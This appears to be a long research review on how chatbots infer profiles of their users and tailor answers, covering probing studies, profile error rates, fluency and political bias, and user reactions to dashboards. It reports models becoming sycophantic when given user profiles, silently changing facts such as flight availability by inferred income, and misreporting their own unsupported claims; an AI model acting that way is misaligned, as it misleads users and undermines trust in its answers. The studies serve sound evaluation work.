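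Steering changed the facts the model gave as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income. Chen and colleagues then showed users the probes' readings on a dashboard with controls for changing them.

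A probe could reach these high accuracies by learning stereotypes, because the conversations came from language models told to make each user typical of a group. The accuracy for education is the most doubtful. If GPT-4 couldn't tell a user's education from the text, a probe that is right 96% of the time may be detecting habits in how the models wrote each kind of character.

Viegas (2024), a co-author of the Harvard study, raised a related doubt in a talk. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might be responding to the word "Rolls-Royce" and not to any representation of its owner. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until someone compares it with how well the input text alone predicts the same thing. Garg made that comparison for four influential probing studies, including one on users'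 demographics, and found that some of their claims held up while the text itself largely explained others. Accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 therefore can't show by themselves that LLaMa2Chat inferred anything about its users beyond what their words revealed. The steering results are separate evidence that the activations affect the answers, but pushing the model towards vocabulary about cheap travel might have much the same effect as changing its representation of the user.

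This distinction matters less to people reading an explanation than to researchers. A model that simplifies its answer because of a reader's vocabulary has tailored it, whether or not it represents the reader's education anywhere.

### Later work on newer models

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) designed their experiment to separate what users say about themselves from stereotypes about people like them. They used three newer open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and wrote the users' messages from templates. They trained their probes only on introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and on greetings that gave no information about the user, so the probes could not learn stereotypes from the training data. They then ran the probes on conversations in which a user went on to ask about food, drinks, hobbies or the user's own character.

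When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what users had said about themselves. Llama's probes were still over 90% accurate after six rounds of conversation, while OLMo's accuracy for age fell to 67%. When users gave no information about themselves and asked about things that people associate with one group, the activations shifted towards that group, particularly for gender and race. This sometimes happened even when the user had stated a different identity. For example, Gemma came to treat a man as a woman after he asked about clothing design and other hobbies that people associate with women. All three models made this kind of mistake about gender. Steering the activations back towards the stated identity largely corrected it.

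Most real conversations don't contain six stereotyped questions in a row, so these experiments probably exaggerate how often a chatbot disregards a fact the user has stated. They still show that a chatbot may stop using what you tell it about yourself, even within a single conversation.

Inferring such characteristics from less artificial conversations appears to be much harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat both random guessing and a baseline that always chose the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. On one dataset, the Community Alignment Dataset, the F1 score for probes on Gemma, averaged across groups, mostly stayed below 0.3. That figure is not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' accuracies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the synthetic conversations made the task far easier.

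Probes can also find only what researchers train them to look for, and four demographic categories are little help in predicting whether someone will follow a paragraph on plasma cells. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, presents decoders, which are models trained to take in another model's activations and describe that model's assumptions about its user. One of the researchers' concerns is that a chatbot could reinforce unfounded fears if it assumes the user is paranoid. Their decoder was more accurate than asking the model directly, and it predicted how the model would behave when they edited its activations.

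Ordinary users can only find out what a chatbot has inferred about them by asking it, which is unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models would not state a user's characteristics when asked, even though probes could detect them in the models' activations.

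## How often are inferred profiles wrong, and what does that do to the answer?

Users usually can't see what a chatbot has inferred about them, so researchers measure its mistakes in other ways. Some ask outsiders to check each inferred statement against the conversations it came from, and some ask the person described. Others give a model a few facts about someone and count the claims that go beyond them. The error rates range from about 9% to 42%, largely because the studies count different things as errors. A true inference can also make an answer worse, for example if the model uses it where it's irrelevant or becomes too quick to agree with the user.

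### Statements that go beyond the evidence

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared profiles inferred from real conversations with profiles inferred from synthetic ones. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, used each person's chats to list statements about them, such as that they work as a Java developer. Three paid annotators checked the statements against the chats and marked each one "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense". They judged 1,983 statements about 77 people, 47 from WildChat and 30 from three synthetic datasets.

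The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the statements when the conversations were real. Synthetic conversations usually start from a list of traits that the simulated user is supposed to reveal, whereas real people mostly ask about whatever they need. Most research on personalisation uses synthetic users, so it probably makes inferred profiles look more reliable than they are.

In all, the annotators marked 1,225 statements as uncertain or wrong. This number probably includes every statement that at least one of the three doubted. GPT-5.4 sorted them by the likely reason:

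- **Overgeneralisation (53.9%):** the model turned a single event into a lasting trait. For example, it concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French.
- **Missing evidence (20.3%):** the chat did not support the statement.
- **Confusing the task with the person (16.1%):** a user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.
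- **Too tied to the task (6.0%):** the statement described the immediate request and said nothing lasting about the user.
- **Other reasons (3.7%).**

These are shares of the doubted statements, so overgeneralisation affected about a third of all 1,983 statements. The reasons are also GPT-5.4's interpretation of the annotators' labels. Still, overgeneralisation is an especially awkward error for a system that tailors explanations. Such a system might conclude from one basic statistics question that someone is a beginner, when they may only have forgotten a definition.

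The annotators agreed only modestly (kappa = 0.31). As outsiders, they could judge whether a chat supported a statement, but not whether the statement was true. The person who wanted a French translation, for example, may really be learning French. Zhang and colleagues also identified users by their internet addresses, so some "users" could be households or offices. A profile that blended two people might look well supported without describing either of them.

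Zhang and colleagues then added a checking step. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels to flag doubtful statements, which Llama revised. In a test on 250 statements, the average share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The checker caught 93% of the problematic statements, but about four in ten of those it flagged were fine.

The rise in acceptance doesn't show that the profiles became more useful. "Once asked for a French translation" is easier to defend than "is learning French", but it gives a system much less information for tailoring its answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the revised profiles led to better answers.

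Models also make unsupported claims about users while writing for them, whether or not they store the claims. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary users, for example that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee. The models then completed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing their apartment. An AI judge classified all 143,616 claims the models made about the users. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims had no basis in the three facts or rested only on a stereotype. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator who classified 400 of the claims agreed with the judge on 95%.

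Some of these errors come from the tasks, since describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires inventing details. The error rate was 58% for the apartment and 27% for the gift. When the models only had to list inferences from the same facts, with evidence, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A chatbot could therefore answer "What do you know about me?" carefully and still rely on much looser guesses when it writes something personal.

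Self-reported rates of unsupported claims are also a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but had the highest rate according to the judge. Across the models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.60. That correlation is uncertain with so few models, but there is no sign that models with lower self-reported rates make fewer unsupported claims.

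### Researchers judge their own profiles

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, let people judge inferences about themselves. Their system, MyScholarQA, answers research questions with long reports based on published papers. Each of 21 computer scientists chose five papers they had written, admired or needed for a project. The system used these to infer a profile of the person's knowledge, beliefs, research style, writing style and audience. When the person asked a question, it suggested ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method, and then wrote the report using the suggestions they picked.

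In 90-minute interviews, the researchers made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and tailored parts of reports. Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints into types. These were the most common complaints about profiles:

| Problem with the profile statement | Share of profile complaints |
|---|---|
| Used terms or details that did not fit the person's field | 27.6% |
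| Applied something true of some of the papers to the person in general | 17.9% |
| Described a habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Drew a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Was true but unimportant to the person | 8.3% |
| Put something too strongly, such as "You are a deep expert in X" | 7.1% |

The percentages are shares of the complaints about profiles, not of all profile statements, since they add up to 100 when three rarer problems are included. If people were dissatisfied with profiles as often as with everything else (27%), only about 2% of statements were exaggerations such as "deep expert", and about 5% applied a partial truth too broadly, much like the overgeneralisation in the WildChat profiles. The 5% may be lower than the WildChat figure because five papers that someone chose to represent their interests are better evidence about them than a handful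 of routine chatbot requests.

These profiles rarely overstate expertise, but when they do, the system may leave the basics out of its explanations. Papers are also an uncertain guide to expertise, because participants could include ones they wished they had written, and people can admire a paper without understanding all of it.

Automated tests had missed these problems. Before the interviews, Balepur and colleagues tested the profile step on simulated researchers, and an AI judge rated 97% of the statements as consistent with the papers they cited. A statement can pass that test and still misrepresent the person, for example by mistaking a convention of their field for a personal habit.

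After the interviews, Balepur and colleagues tested whether four AI judges could have predicted the complaints, giving them the same information as the participants, plus definitions of each problem and six examples. Every output that a participant disliked came with two that the same person liked, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. Some types of problem had few examples, so a judge with a slight ability to predict complaints could have failed the test. Automated checks may be better at spotting missing evidence, as RoBERTa did, than at predicting what a person will object to.

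Here are these error rates alongside those of two studies that inferred profiles from chats and emails:

| Study | What people or models checked | Who judged | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | ChatGPT's saved memories | GPT-4o | 9% weakly supported or unsupported |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Statements inferred from emails | The people described | 24% inaccurate |
| Balepur and colleagues | Profiles, suggestions and reports based on papers | The people described | 27% unsatisfactory |
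| Zhang and colleagues | 250 statements inferred from chats | Paid outsiders | 42% not accepted |
| Sun and colleagues | Claims in personalised writing | An AI judge | 42% stereotyped or unsupported |

ChatGPT's memories probably have the lowest error rate because most of them repeat what the user said. Error rates are higher when a system goes further beyond the user's words. None of these studies measured how often systems misjudge what someone knows, which is the error that matters most for explanations. In *RecQuest*, even the best method made that mistake about half the time.

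### Correct but irrelevant

Even an accurate profile helps only if the system applies it to the right requests. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired statements about the WildChat users with 41 new requests, then had the three annotators and five models judge whether each statement should affect the reply. The annotators each marked about 20% of the statements as relevant, while the models marked between 40% and 60%.

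In one example, a user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and the profile said that the user was creative. A small model, Qwen3-4B, classified this trait as relevant because a creative person might like more examples. After the model was trained on the annotators' decisions, its output described the request as one for a basic definition, which shouldn't depend on personality.

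A program that always ignored the profile would have matched the annotators' majority view about 82% of the time, because they considered so few details relevant. The five models matched it 53% to 72% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's usefulness, because the program would also ignore the details that would help. The trained version of Qwen3-4B matched the annotators 87% of the time, so a model can learn to be more selective.

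Using a second model to check the first would probably not help much. The models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), and much more than the models agreed with the annotators (0.30). The models seem to share a tendency to use whatever information they have about a person.

Zhang and colleagues' third experiment removed both sources of error by giving the models only the details that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators then compared each model's personalised answer with a generic one. They rated the personalised answer as no better in 54.6% of cases, including ties, though the average rating slightly favoured the personalised answers (3.18 on a five-point scale, where 3 means no preference). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, while personalisation made the answers from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, worse.

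All five models rated the personalised answers higher than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Some of the open models preferred answers that explicitly mentioned the user's traits, for example by beginning "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions. A company that used one of these models to evaluate its chatbot might train the chatbot to mention users' interests without improving its explanations.

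The annotators were guessing what would suit a stranger, and their ratings of the answers were only weakly correlated (0.33). Real users may see more value in personalisation. In a preliminary study of MyScholarQA, all five participants preferred their personalised report to a generic one. But they had themselves chosen how to tailor it, and they liked the system's personalised suggestions no more often than its generic ones (about 60% of the time for both).

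Personalisation can also make a system's suggestions fit the question less well. In Balepur and colleagues' automated tests, 16% to 28% of personalised suggestions conflicted with the user's question, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% of generic ones. With at least some models, conflicts were more common when the question was far from the person's usual field, which is also when people are most likely to need a good explanation.

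### Poorer answers for less fluent users

Balepur and colleagues checked MyScholarQA's profiles of simulated researchers and found one that inferred "a potential non-native English writing background" from awkward phrasing. None of the real participants received such a statement, but other research suggests that the way people write, or what a model knows about their background, can affect the quality of the answers they get.

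*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an early test with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Researchers put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question on science or common misconceptions. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. They also refused to answer more often and were more likely to be condescending. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on who is asking, so the drop in accuracy can't be justified as tailoring. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the biographies stated the traits outright, so the models didn't have to infer them.

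In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested newer models without any biographies. They had a language model translate real requests that people had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, into English at different levels of skill. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open models. An AI judge rated the answers, using a good translation of each request as a guide to what the user had meant.

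Less fluent requests got worse answers. For each extra point on one of the four-point fluency scales, the answer's rating rose by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, which would add up to 0.12 to 0.42 points from the bottom of a fluency scale to the top. The models didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with a limited vocabulary or poor organisation got replies with the same weaknesses. That is unhelpful for people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write well in English.

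This is evidence that the answers are unequal, but not necessarily that an inferred profile caused the difference. A badly organised request may be harder to answer. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so some of them lost part of it. The judge's ratings were moderately correlated with those of human annotators (0.55), and the study covers only the first reply. Users can ask again, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the extra effort is itself a burden that fluent users don't face.

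Mistakes in inferred profiles may be more common for some groups than others. For example, a Harvard dashboard that showed people a model's estimates of them was less accurate for women.

### Answers that follow a person's politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would guess a user's politics and adapt to them. They created one imaginary user with typical US Republican views, one with typical Democratic views, and a neutral one with no stated views. The first two expressed opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes but never named a party. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

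ChatGPT's answers matched the politics that each user's opinions implied. It used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic user. The pattern was similar whether the opinions were in ChatGPT's memory or in custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. The study was small and qualitative, and it tested only GPT-4o, whose answers vary between attempts anyway, so it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

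Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT's memory can be unpredictable. Repeating the opinions up to ten times produced no memories. They had to discuss abortion with ChatGPT for eight messages before it saved anything, and it then saved a long summary of the user's reasons. It saved the next two opinions after a single message each, but eleven messages about gun rights from the Republican user produced no memory.

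In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then explained policies on topics such as immigration and healthcare, both with and without each student's chat history. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views.

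On average, the chat history made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Claude's explanations were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views when it had described the student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was 0.24 points. The problem here comes from accurate profiles, because someone who wants to understand the arguments over a policy may learn less from an explanation that already matches their view, and may not notice what is missing.

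### Agreement that grows with stored context

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the models became more agreeable when they had information about the user. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote each post so that any student could plausibly have asked it. They then used GPT-4o to check whether a model's reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

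When the models had no information about the user, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's did not suggest any fault. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student's chats, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, which had a baseline of 73%. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

It did not matter whether the model understood the student's personality correctly. The full chat histories contained more information than the summaries but had much smaller effects on Gemini (12 points) and Claude (2 points). The summaries came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of the increase. Llama became more agreeable after reading long conversations unrelated to the user, which suggests that any long context can have this effect on some models.

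The newest and largest test of this kind comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular imaginary user. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The researchers counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a correction or a caveat.

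Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages.

Other conditions help to show what causes the increase:

| What the models saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
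|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation on maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation on maths, science and coding, without a profile | −1.45 |

A profile of a different person made little difference, so agreement depends on how well the profile fits the claim. A wrong profile might therefore do little harm if it is unrelated to the question, but it could do more if it attributes to users the view they are asking about. For example, ChatGPT might record from one casual remark that a user distrusts vaccines, and the user might later ask whether adults need tetanus boosters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test mistakes like this.

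Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a far smaller increase than Jain and colleagues found for Gemini and Claude, but the studies measured different things. Jain and colleagues used moral questions about personal conflicts, counted any reply that didn't suggest a fault, and told the models to personalise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues covered a wider range of claims, but used imaginary users and messages designed to invite agreement. Neither figure measures how often a real chatbot agrees when it shouldn't. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that developers can make the effect very small.

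### Can a wrong profile confirm itself?

If a system mistakes an expert for a novice and gives a simple explanation, the expert may also ask a follow-up question in the same simple terms, which could reinforce the mistake.

Suppose a chatbot thinks a user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and gives simple answers to be safe. It assumes that novices ask plainly worded questions 80% of the time and experts 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each plain question doubles the odds that the user is a novice. After three plain questions, the odds are eight to one, so the chatbot is 89% sure the user is a novice.

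Experts who have just read a simple answer may borrow its wording. If that makes them ask plain questions 70% of the time, each plain question is very weak evidence that the user isn't an expert, and the correct probability of that after three is only 60%. An expert would then ask three plain questions in a row about 34% of the time, compared with 6% if the answers had no effect on their wording. The chatbot misjudges these users because it doesn't account for this effect.

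No study seems to have measured this whole loop, but there is evidence about its separate steps. The first step, the effect of the user's wording on the answer, is fairly well supported. Zhou and colleagues found that models' replies reflect the vocabulary and organisation of the request. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models with people in conversations from radio interviews. Llama 3 models that had not been trained to follow instructions generally matched their partner's use of small words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, more closely than people did. Instruction training brought the smallest model closer to the human level for most kinds of word.

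The second step, in which the answer influences the user's next question, has the least evidence. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that people imitate one another's speech, so it would be surprising if users never picked up a chatbot's wording. But nobody seems to have tested whether simpler explanations lead knowledgeable people to ask simpler questions. Some would probably ask for more detail instead, which would help correct the profile.

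The third step, from the next question to the profile, depends on how the system updates what it has stored. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 models kept a memory of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of about 19 inferred attributes to 125. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries from one round to the next, and no model removed an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

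The pilot had only two users, so its results are at most suggestive, and the models were instructed to keep earlier entries. It also didn't measure whether the stored inferences changed what the users said next. Shaikh and colleagues' design does revise its inferences, but it doesn't account for the possibility that its own answers produced some of the evidence.

Tutoring programs are partly protected from the loop because they mark students' answers. A chatbot that only receives questions has no such check unless it also asks the user questions.

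In its experiment, the ExPerT chatbot avoided building on its own earlier mistakes because its examples of earlier questions came with the users' own ratings. If a released version used its own past estimates instead, an early mistake could affect all later estimates.

An experiment could measure this loop, in which a chatbot's first guess about a user's knowledge shapes the evidence it uses to check that guess. Researchers would recruit people who do equally well on a test of some subject, then randomly give half of them a chatbot that starts with the right estimate of their knowledge and half a chatbot that starts with an estimate that is too low. Both chatbots would update their estimates as people asked questions. The loop would be weak if the two groups' estimates converged within a few questions, and stronger if the gap persisted or grew.

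## How do people react when they are shown their inferred profile?

Users could catch some of these mistakes if a chatbot showed them its inferences. Researchers have tried this with small groups. Participants mostly found their profiles interesting and thought most entries were right, but they strongly disliked a few. Some had not realised that a chatbot could form such a profile.

### What people expect a model to infer

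*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can predict what a language model will infer from text. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each of 240 US adults was given four short comments, each of which let a model infer one fact about the writer. For example, "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" suggested that the writer was single. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight facts, including the writer's age, education and occupation.

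Participants rated the right fact "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing at random from the five-point scale. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Education probably matters most for explanations among the eight kinds of fact, and participants' rate for it was between 42% and 50%.

Even 48% is a generous measure, because a person who rated everything "very likely" would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gave half the credit for ruling out the wrong facts. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.50 for anyone who gave the same answer to every question. People who used chatbots daily did not do detectably better than people who rarely used them.

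The researchers then revealed the right fact and asked participants to reword the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their versions worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool for removing explicit identifiers such as names, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it found something to change. In one comment, a taxi driver wrote about getting more respect from people for driving them around. A participant changed this to being taken more seriously for giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

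Most people paraphrased, but this worked least well. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting words and 67% for replacing a detail with a more general one. The researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites for this sample, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

The comments were synthetic, and people may be better at judging their own messages. They would probably also care more about their own, since 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four facts they saw. But the results suggest that careful wording is a poor way to control a profile. Someone who keeps getting answers meant for beginners would similarly have to guess which of their words made them seem like one.

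### Inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues tested their software, the Reflective Layer, with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. It read up to 100 recent conversations from each person and produced an average of 411 inferences.

Participants browsed the inferences about them for 15 to 20 minutes and chose six that stood out, one each about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each category, the software then added the inference it had scored as most sensitive among those the participant had not chosen. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the group rated 215 inferences.

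Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate, close to the share in Shaikh and colleagues' study of emails. Their comfort with the system having made an inference averaged 3.97 out of 5. When they rated their feelings afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33 out of 5 and "upset" averaged 1.67. One participant said the tool was almost like a journal because it revealed patterns they had missed when reading their own chats.

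The accuracy figure covers only a non-random sample of about 3% of the software's inferences, so it may not hold for whole profiles. It may also be too high because people are easily persuaded that a description fits them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague statements as descriptions of themselves, and reports that people find made-up AI predictions about themselves more valid when the predictions are positive. One of the Reflective Layer's inferences was about perseverance under strain, which many people would recognise in themselves, whereas they would be much less likely to mistakenly accept a specific inference such as "works as a nurse".

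People can also be impressed by an AI's understanding and still prefer their own account. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot over one to seven weeks. A language model then used each person's chats to fill in a values questionnaire that the person had also completed. Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But when participants compared the two resulting charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

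### Wrong, unnecessary or unexpected

Average comfort was high in the Reflective Layer study, but 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at only 1 or 2.

Wrong inferences were the most likely to cause discomfort. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate (roughly two thirds), but with only 15 of the 166 accurate ones (9%). Monteiro and colleagues call the 22 cases misrepresentation. In one, a participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about them. Another participant found that the software had treated a single request as a habit.

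People can also object to accurate inferences. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not worth the system knowing, which the researchers call an overstep. In the interviews, 12 people objected to inferences from one part of their life turning up in another. For example, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Nine didn't see how an inference would be useful. Five thought the subject was too sensitive, including one who did not want anyone to learn about their unpublished research.

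People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences they rated high on both averaged 1.74 for comfort, while the 82 they rated lowest on both averaged 4.82. Twelve that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, so people seem to tolerate an intrusive inference much better when they expect it. When they did not expect it, they objected less to its content than to how the system could have made it. One woman did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but had not expected her chats to reveal it.

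Telling people in advance what a system can infer might therefore prevent some of the discomfort, though Monteiro and colleagues did not test this. It wouldn't help with misrepresentation, because wrong inferences would still need correcting.

### Correction, restriction and expiry

Participants wanted different remedies for these problems. They wanted wrong inferences to be corrected, meaning changed or removed. The woman whose single request the chatbot had treated as a habit wanted to reply to the inference and say that she had only asked once. When an inference was accurate but they considered it private, people often wanted restriction, which leaves the inference in place but limits who may use it or for what.

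Suppose a chatbot wrongly infers that a nurse knows little about drugs and correctly infers that she has diabetes. Its explanations would stay too basic until someone corrected the first inference, even if it were hidden from advertisers. She only wants to keep the second inference from other companies, but deleting it would also stop the chatbot from mentioning diabetes when she asks about diet, even though she may find that useful.

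Some inferences only need to expire. One participant in the Reflective Layer study wanted the system to use certain information for a single task and then forget it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, reports similar complaints. One user's companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current, and another user thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. A third complained that the companion still treated them as guarded even when they spoke openly. A note about a cold or a mood is true when the system makes it, so the user has no reason to correct it then.

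People who look at what ChatGPT has stored react in much the same way. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, 14 participants reviewed their own saved memories and generally found them accurate, although some were out of date or came from one-off conversations. Their main concerns were privacy and whether ChatGPT should keep the memories at all. Some distinguished between memory about a project and memory about themselves, and the study found a preference for project memory.

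In two larger studies with a total of 458 people, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*) also found that participants wanted control over what a model associated with their name, even when they did not consider the associations a privacy violation. A name gives a model much less to work with than a chat history, and GPT-4o could predict only 11 of 50 features of ordinary people with at least 60% accuracy.

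### Who may use an inference

Monteiro and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would be with three uses of each inference. The ratings are out of 5:

| Who would use the inference, and for what | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
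| Third-party tools, to personalise actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy in general gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. People reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had made no such agreement with advertisers. Some wanted to approve each action involving third-party tools.

Each question combined a recipient with a use, so the ratings can't show whether people object to advertisers or to advertising. Many participants also had only a vague idea of what a third-party tool would do. They gave advertisers and tools the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences.

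The 3.75 for the platform doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy with personalised explanations. The question described the use as improving the "relevance and quality" of conversations, which few people would oppose, without mentioning that a chatbot might leave things out. One participant was bothered more by a chatbot changing how it talked to them, as personalised explanations do, than by visible recommendations.

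When the researchers analysed all the ratings together, people were more comfortable with the platform using an inference if they found it useful, but accuracy made no detectable difference on its own. People may therefore accept a slightly wrong profile if they think it helps them.

### Watching the profile form

While people were chatting, Chen and colleagues showed them a dashboard, TalkTuner, with the probes' estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and a confidence percentage for each. When the researchers instead asked LLaMa2Chat directly to guess the user's gender, it refused in 88% of their test conversations.

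Nineteen participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the dashboard, and one with a version of the dashboard that let them change the estimates and get a new answer.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight of the 19 participants expressed surprise that the model had a profile of them or that the profile was so accurate. But all 19 had college degrees, and almost certainly all were between 18 and 64, which the dashboard counted as one age group. A program that described every user as a college-educated adult woman would have been right about 86% of the time. The participants were too alike to test the estimates properly, though the estimates may still have been useful, since LLaMa2Chat had no information about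 who had volunteered.

Averaged over all turns, including early ones when the model had little information, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Only six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the model misclassified three of them. It classified one as a man with little schooling after she said she didn't own any dresses, and another the same way after she asked for camping ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between men and women may not be statistically significant.

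A wrong guess about a user's schooling could make an explanation much worse. When the researchers steered the model towards a user with little schooling and asked about molecular biology, it compared DNA to a special book and RNA to a delivery boy, and wrongly described a protein as a new copy of the cell. When steered towards a college graduate, it correctly said that cells translate RNA into proteins. Steering may affect a model more strongly than its own guess would in an ordinary conversation, and LLaMa2Chat is an old model, so current chatbots probably make fewer errors of this kind.

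### Controls, and better answers from a false profile

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study strongly agreed that they wanted to see the profile (6.11 out of 7) and use the controls (6.00). Five said without prompting that they would rather click a button than type their details in every prompt. Participants said they were more willing to use the full dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. The study randomised the order of the tasks but apparently not the order of the interfaces, so some of that preference may come from having just tried something new.

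The controls were most useful when the profile was wrong. One man who had said nothing about his gender kept getting dress suggestions, and the dashboard showed him why. He would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for a man, so he wanted the profile corrected rather than gender ignored.

A correct profile did not always produce the best answer. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings did not match who she was. Three other participants noticed longer or more detailed answers with the male setting. Another found that answers became much shorter when they changed the settings for education or socioeconomic status. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he moved the socioeconomic status setting towards low, the chatbot planned eight days.

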